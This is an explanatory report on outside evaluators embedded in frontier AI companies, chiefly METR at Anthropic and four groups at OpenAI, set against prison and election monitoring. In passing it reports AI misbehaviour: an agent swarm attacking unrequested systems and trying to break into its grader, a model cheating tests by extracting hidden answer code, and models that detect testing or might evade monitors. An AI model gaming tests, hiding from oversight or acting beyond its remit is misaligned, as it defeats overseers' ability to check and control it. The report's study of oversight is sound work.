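# Independent observers inside frontier AI safety evaluations, and what prison and election monitoring teach about them

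## Why a company's own safety tests are hard to check, and what an observer does

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangers and publish reports on the results, but outsiders have had to take much of what those reports contain on trust. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside assessors work inside the company with much the same access as staff. Later that month six companies agreed at the White House to bring in external auditors or evaluators. It is unclear whether these outsiders will give the public better reason to believe a company's safety claims. Prisons and elections have had outside observers for decades, and researchers have studied what the observers see, what they may report and whether people behave better when they are present.

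### What a company tests and what it publishes

A frontier model is a very large program, trained on text, images and code, that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so its makers find out what it does largely by trying it. This is why they need safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A capability test might set the model to break into a practice computer network. A behaviour test might put it in a simulated office with a chance to cheat. Companies usually file behaviour tests under "alignment", the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. In a safeguard test, people try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse.

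Companies publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model's release and describes how the model did on the tests. In a risk report, the company assesses the dangers its models pose, describes its precautions, and argues that the remaining danger is tolerable. Companies sometimes redact these reports before publishing them, as Anthropic did with its August 2026 risk report.

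A company might, for example, test whether its new model could help someone with modest training make a dangerous virus. Its staff write a few hundred questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, which virologists learn about at the bench rather than from a textbook. They choose which version of the model to test, since the public version will refuse such questions and an internal one may not. They decide how many attempts it gets, whether it may search the web, and how much effort to spend finding prompts that bring out its best work. They set the score above which the company will treat the model as dangerous. Then they mark the answers, and someone writes a paragraph on the results for the system card.

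Each of those choices affects the result. Very obscure questions or lazy prompting can make a capable model look harmless. A reader who learns from the card that the model scored below the threshold can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test was too weak to find it, and can't rerun the test. The company has good reason to keep the questions secret, since publishing them could help an attacker and they would also end up in the training data of later models. The version of the model without refusals never leaves the company, and the public version refuses to answer the questions.

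Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded part of this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The company also has a financial interest in the result. A score above the threshold means costly safeguards or a delayed release, while competitors continue as before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules for the industry, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and speaking of a potential market of $30 trillion. Outsiders can't tell an honest low score from one produced to suit the company, though none of this shows that anyone manipulates the results.

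Safety tests could also mislead even if the company were completely trustworthy. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. An observer who watches every step the staff take could therefore still be wrong about how the model acts when nobody is testing it.

### Five kinds of outsider

People in this field use "observer", "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably, although the roles have very different powers. They differ in who designs the test, who can compel access, and who publishes the findings.

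| Role | Who designs the test | Who can compel access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | The company | Nobody; the company invites | The observer, on agreed terms |
| Evaluator | The evaluator | Nobody; the company agrees | The evaluator, or the company in its system card |
| Auditor | The auditor, working from a standard or the company's own policy | Nobody, unless a law requires an audit | Usually the company, if it chooses to |
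| Inspector | A public authority | The inspector, by law | The authority |
| Resident supervisor | A public authority, continuously | The supervisor, by law | Often nobody; findings go to the authority and the company |

These are pure types, and real arrangements mix them. The biology test shows what each would add.

An observer sits with the company's team while it runs the questions. The observer can confirm that the staff used the questions chosen beforehand, tested the model the company later released, counted every run and did not change the threshold after the score came in. These checks rule out several ways of cheating, but they do not fix a badly designed test. An observer with the right training can say publicly that the design looked poor. The observer cannot stop the test or the release.

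An evaluator tests the model with different questions, perhaps written by virologists the evaluator hired, and works independently to get the best answers the model can give. This gives the public a second measurement to compare with the company's. The value of that measurement still depends on the company, which supplies the model and decides how much time and computing power the evaluator gets and whether the evaluator can test the version that doesn't refuse requests.

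An auditor has a narrower task, which is to check whether staff followed the company's written policy. Suppose the policy says the company will run the biology test on every new model and add certain safeguards if the score is above a certain level. The auditor samples the records to find out whether staff did so. A company with an undemanding policy can easily pass such an audit, unless the auditor's terms also cover the policy itself.

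An inspector, by contrast, has a legal right to arrive on a date the company did not choose, demand the logs of runs left out of the system card, and interview junior staff without their managers in the room. A company that refuses faces a penalty.

A resident supervisor has the same legal backing and stays on site permanently. The supervisor could therefore observe early decisions, such as the team's debate over where to set the threshold, weeks before the test. Banks are the familiar example, and Amodei cites them as a precedent. However, supervisors commonly report to their agency in confidence, so the public knows that someone is watching but learns little about what they find.

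Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company for a period, with some of the access its staff have. Most people now given that title do more than observe. In Amodei's description, they would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, which is close to auditing. They would also report incidents and help evaluate the alignment of finished models and of the training process. They would work on site as a supervisor does, but without a supervisor's legal powers. METR, a research non-profit, does this mix of work inside Anthropic. Plain witnessing is rarer. In that role, an outsider watches the company run its own test and then states whether it ran as described. This is the closest equivalent in AI to what an election observer does at a polling station.

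### The pledges of September 2026

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic harm within six to twelve months.

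Amodei proposed slowing the growth of capabilities in three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He put the evaluators first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can verify it. Anthropic committed immediately to the first step only. It offered a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with access to systems, documents and people close to what the company's own risk assessors have. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the offer as permanent the same day, but Amodei's word was "ongoing". He also asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

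Other chief executives answered within the week. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf. Altman also said that he too would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft called his company very supportive of the idea but did not invite evaluators in. By 18 September a coalition of evaluation groups had replied with a letter setting out their conditions.

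On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The two-page text commits them to four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models in training and in use, for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for models that break into other systems unasked. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outsider checks it as well. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems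 they identify.

As reported, the accord commits companies to less outside scrutiny than Amodei's pledge does. Each company must partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the ANI report carried in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The "or" allows a company to hire an auditor and no evaluator. The outsider examines the company's controls but has no stated duty to examine the training process or run new tests on a model. Neither ANI nor Mascellino reports any term on employee-like access, the length of the outsider's stay or a right to publish. The signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence, yet the outsider's reports go to the directors. A firm could meet the reported terms by visiting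 once a year, sampling some records and writing privately to the board.

The accord is also not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the outcome as a decision to stick with self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories did acknowledge that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

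Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic and wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry". "Similar" somewhat overstates the likeness. The accord does not distinguish embedded evaluators from testing and auditing, whereas Amodei lists them as separate principles for legislation in the same essay.

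The accord set no dates, but the six companies added some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

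### Why prisons and elections

Doubts about these arrangements followed soon after the pledges. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one of them. A desk and a login do not inform the public until someone competent has examined the right things and reported on them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In October, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

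Prison visitors and election observers have long faced the same doubts, because the party they watch controls their access and wants a good verdict. A prison's managers hold the keys, know which cells they would rather not show, and benefit from a report that finds nothing wrong. A government that invites foreigners to watch its election decides whom to admit and hopes they will call the vote fair. The public cannot inspect either for itself, so it depends on observers who were let in by those they are judging. An AI company that opens its offices to evaluators is in much the same position as the prison or the government.

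Four questions apply to any arrangement of this kind. What can the observers see, and who decides what they can't see? Who chooses them and pays them? What may they say afterwards, to whom, and who can cut passages beforehand? Does their presence change how the people they watch behave, and if so, does it change behavior everywhere or only where the observers are looking?

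## METR's assessors inside Anthropic

METR has tested AI models since March 2023, when it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It lists more than a dozen evaluations since then. Each covered one or two models, usually around the time of their release. But a company's staff may use a model for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole (METR, 2025). METR would rely partly on information it requested from the companies, and would combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

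### A pilot with four companies

METR first tried this between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote one public report covering all four companies.

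The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking permission. It did make small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish certain evaluations, so it had gained some editorial freedom.

METR openly described what it had conceded in return, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice any time before it approved its own material, so a reader who sees four companies named in the report can't tell whether a fifth dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some telling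 details disappeared without a note. METR also chose not to contest many redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR later took part in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

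### The terms of October 2026

On 15 October, about a month after Amodei promised to let evaluators in, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore plans to show this material to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models go wrong and who are independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

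Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

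A company with a veto could block an unwelcome report without the public ever learning that it existed, whereas one that can only redact has to let the report appear, though perhaps with little left to support its conclusions. It then matters a lot whether the evaluator may tell readers what kind of material is missing. METR had published its approach to this the day before the announcement. Under that approach, METR may disclose that a company has used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

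Irene Solaiman is the policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation. She said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR's next report showed how hard it is to make tests repeatable, since nobody can repeat an analysis without the data.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

When Anthropic announced the October terms, METR had already been studying the company for two months under a separate agreement to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves the company and everyone else less time to notice problems with each model.

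The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and saw test scores for released and unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, headcounts, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which model use is measured and sold. METR used most of them to analyse data.

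*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on the company's own records of how those models performed. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

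The published estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It dated an unreleased model from when most employees could start using it. The estimate varied a good deal with the method.

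| What METR estimated | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment from all the evidence, public and redacted | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

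The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their real ability, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than its competitors do.

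Most, but not all, of METR's staff thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Success on such tasks may not carry over to more open-ended work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

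The interviews show why the cause is hard to identify. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not produce a useful result.

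### What the public version left out

METR also compared Anthropic's private assessment with its public one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which described the situation on 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was slightly under two, and Anthropic considered it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version, as Brinsa reported, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

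Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, but it would have led a reader to think the company was further from the threshold of 2 in its safety policy than its own staff believed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, not more computing power or other inputs.

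METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the acceleration study. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its share sale, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

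Outsiders could not have found the difference between the two versions by testing the public models or by reading the public report more closely. This is the clearest case so far of METR's access giving the public information it would otherwise have lacked. But METR's correction came late, appearing in November when the risk report had described the situation in July.

### The redactions and the dispute with Parliament

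For the acceleration study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one over certain sensitive findings in the October terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for reaching them. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR printed a table of what it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

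Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The published figures show how heavily METR's conclusion depends on that judgment. On the index alone, different choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and METR thought most of those choices fitted the data about equally well. A careful outsider with only the public data could conclude that progress had barely sped up. METR's staff settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence they saw but cannot disclose. The 80 percent figure is even harder to check because, as Cotra pointed out, METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Yet the second condition of Anthropic's threshold depends on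 whether AI caused the speed-up. Other experts might also have read the hidden evidence differently. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report at all. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also observed that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the evidence inside Anthropic changed their minds, which is a reason to give their conclusion some weight. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the details could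 show other companies how to go faster.

Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade. On 27 November he sent a letter to Pip White, who leads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the complete report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

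Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. She said the company could not provide the full report or the missing passages because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. She did not explain the redactions individually.

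Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, asking instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

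Byrne's second letter largely answers the first refusal. White had objected that competitors might learn from the material, but members of Parliament do not train AI models. A company could reasonably fear a leak, but White had not raised that. If the concern is only about competitors, a small group of legislators with a technical adviser could read the report under confidentiality and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The public would then have a second opinion from people Anthropic had not chosen. Byrne can ask for this but has not yet cited any power to require it. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

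### Whether METR is a real check

The sharpest criticism of the arrangement came four days after Amodei's essay and a month before Anthropic published its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

As evidence of METR's closeness to AI companies, Gyges cited METR's own statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

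The financial ties are less direct. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Gyges pointed out that the tokens they supply to METR are their product and may be worth millions of dollars. METR also split off from an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of non-profit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent income includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspected that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

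METR has answered the charge of closeness mainly by disclosing its conflicts of interest. During the acceleration study, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR reported this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, which most organisations don't do. Still, the episode supports Gyges's point, because few people have the skills to do this work and AI companies want to hire them.

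METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better answer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report. It published its original review, an updated one, and an account of the differences. It wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public report in roughly the ways the updated review anticipated.

METR went further in November. It accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but said publicly that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that Anthropic could have described its own speed-up more informatively.

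An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would hardly have written these criticisms, and they are better evidence of independence than the acceleration study's headline finding. A company about to sell shares may not much mind an outsider reporting that its products are improving twice as fast as before, even if the outsider finds this alarming. But it gains nothing from an outsider's view that its models may already have passed its own warning line.

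The critics are right that METR is small. Gyges put its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks can study one question carefully, as METR's did, but they can't follow everything a company does. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36, roughly its entire staff. Doing this work across the industry will require many more trained evaluators than METR employs.

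The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, and METR has largely conceded it. In the November report, it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This pressure was already visible in the pilot, when METR set a high bar for contesting redactions and let companies withdraw quietly. Anthropic has also turned down outside testing before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported three days before Amodei's essay that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

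Publicity offers METR some protection. Anthropic has announced the arrangement, named METR and described the access, so ending it early would attract attention that a company quietly leaving the pilot would not have. When Anthropic withdrew the planned check on its use of computing power, METR could say so but could not make the check happen. Gyges compared this with bank supervision, the precedent Amodei had chosen, where the supervisor works for the government and a bank cannot opt out. METR has never claimed such powers. It can tell the public what it found, and readers have reason to take its criticisms seriously, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them or even let it finish its assessment.

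### Accenture as a different kind of evaluator

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Unlike METR, Accenture has a very large workforce and long experience of sending teams into other companies, so it could staff evaluations at several AI companies at once.

Accenture also has business ties to Anthropic that METR does not. In December 2025 the two companies announced a commercial partnership. According to Anthropic, they would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design Claude-based products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore earns more if businesses trust Claude, and a damaging evaluation could hurt its sales. Anthropic's published standard rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture may well meet that standard, since a firm of its size could probably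 survive losing Anthropic's business. But the standard does not cover an evaluator that shares in the commercial success of the product it evaluates. Accenture's ties to Anthropic were disclosed in a press release, while critics had to trace METR's financial links through two intermediaries.

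## OpenAI's pilots with four outside groups

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4, but for years it decided whether they could publish what they found. In November 2026 it agreed to let four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company on looser terms. They see far more than earlier testers did. They still see less than Sam Altman promised in September, and two of them have said so publicly.

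### The terms before the pilots

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) made the older terms public by printing parts of the company's contracts. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements. They could use their results for non-commercial research, but they had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval first. The contracts treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work the assessor based on them. A model counted as unreleased if it was not publicly available on the proposed publication date. The contract terms were also confidential, so assessors needed permission to disclose them.

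OpenAI wrote that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the result. Some assessors got quite deep access. For GPT-5, several groups read the model's chain of thought, and those testing for dangers in biology and cybersecurity used versions with and without safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and retrain, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst that someone could do with the model. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

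Government testers also depended on what the company gave them. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. An outsider who tested only an earlier version of a safeguard can't tell the public whether later fixes work.

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

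The results needed a lot of interpretation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither number, and based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers had to rely on METR's interpretation of OpenAI's own figures, in a post that OpenAI had approved.

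Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR worried more about a future model that seemed to behave well but might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that outsiders can't distinguish these cases by testing a model just before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem in the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

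### What each group examines

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group has its own subject and access. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings rather than its answers.

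| Group | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its own tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts of training and tests, monitoring records |
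| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; documents arguing that a model is safe |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal workings |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries many tasks and the successful attempts shape its later behaviour.)

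*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR would set its own priorities and revise its experiments as it went, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring. That test would follow an earlier exercise of the same kind.

The assignments are short. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, had recommended a more permanent arrangement, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can establish whether a set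 of tests is good, but the company may replace those tests soon after the visitors leave.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each of the group's embedded staff also needs OpenAI's approval, and the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is sensible because these people will handle unreleased models, but the public has to trust that OpenAI won't use it to keep out critics.

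Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three groups. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish findings along the way. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a group that works mainly for the company's researchers gives the public a weaker independent check than one that works mainly on a public report.

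### What the groups may publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, a change from the 2025 contracts. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

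Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it, a restriction that survives from the older contracts. Outsiders can test released models themselves to some extent, but they have no other way to learn about the models that OpenAI uses only internally. The pilot's findings on those models will reach the company and its directors but not the public.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it can raise the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the committee, or it can go directly to the committee. OpenAI calls the committee independent, and its members can put pressure on managers that outside readers can't. But appeals stay within OpenAI's own organisation, and Transluce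 doesn't mention any duty on the committee's members to explain their decisions publicly.

Both groups can also tell readers about the limits of their access. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI allowed or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Under the 2025 contracts, an assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to describe such terms. Each refusal may now hurt the company, because readers will hear about it. They still won't learn what the missing material contained, so they can only lower their confidence in the report's conclusions.

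OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before they are published, according to the principles for outside assessors it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding concerns the company's own conduct, which attackers can't exploit.

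### If an employee says that a test was skipped

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells someone from Apollo that her team skipped a test because the schedule was tight. The test would have shown whether a new model tries to switch off the software that monitors it.

The engineer can speak freely to Apollo only if OpenAI has approved her in advance. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can also ask OpenAI to let them talk to people who are not on the list.

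Even if she is on the list, Apollo can't publish what she said based on her word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is correct. If OpenAI gives one, Apollo can report that the team skipped the test. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Apollo can also publish without an attestation if it establishes the fact independently. It might search the test records for that model, if its agreed access covers them. An entry marked "cancelled" would be good evidence. A missing entry would be weaker evidence, because the results might be stored somewhere Apollo can't look. The team's messages from that week might settle the matter, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other.

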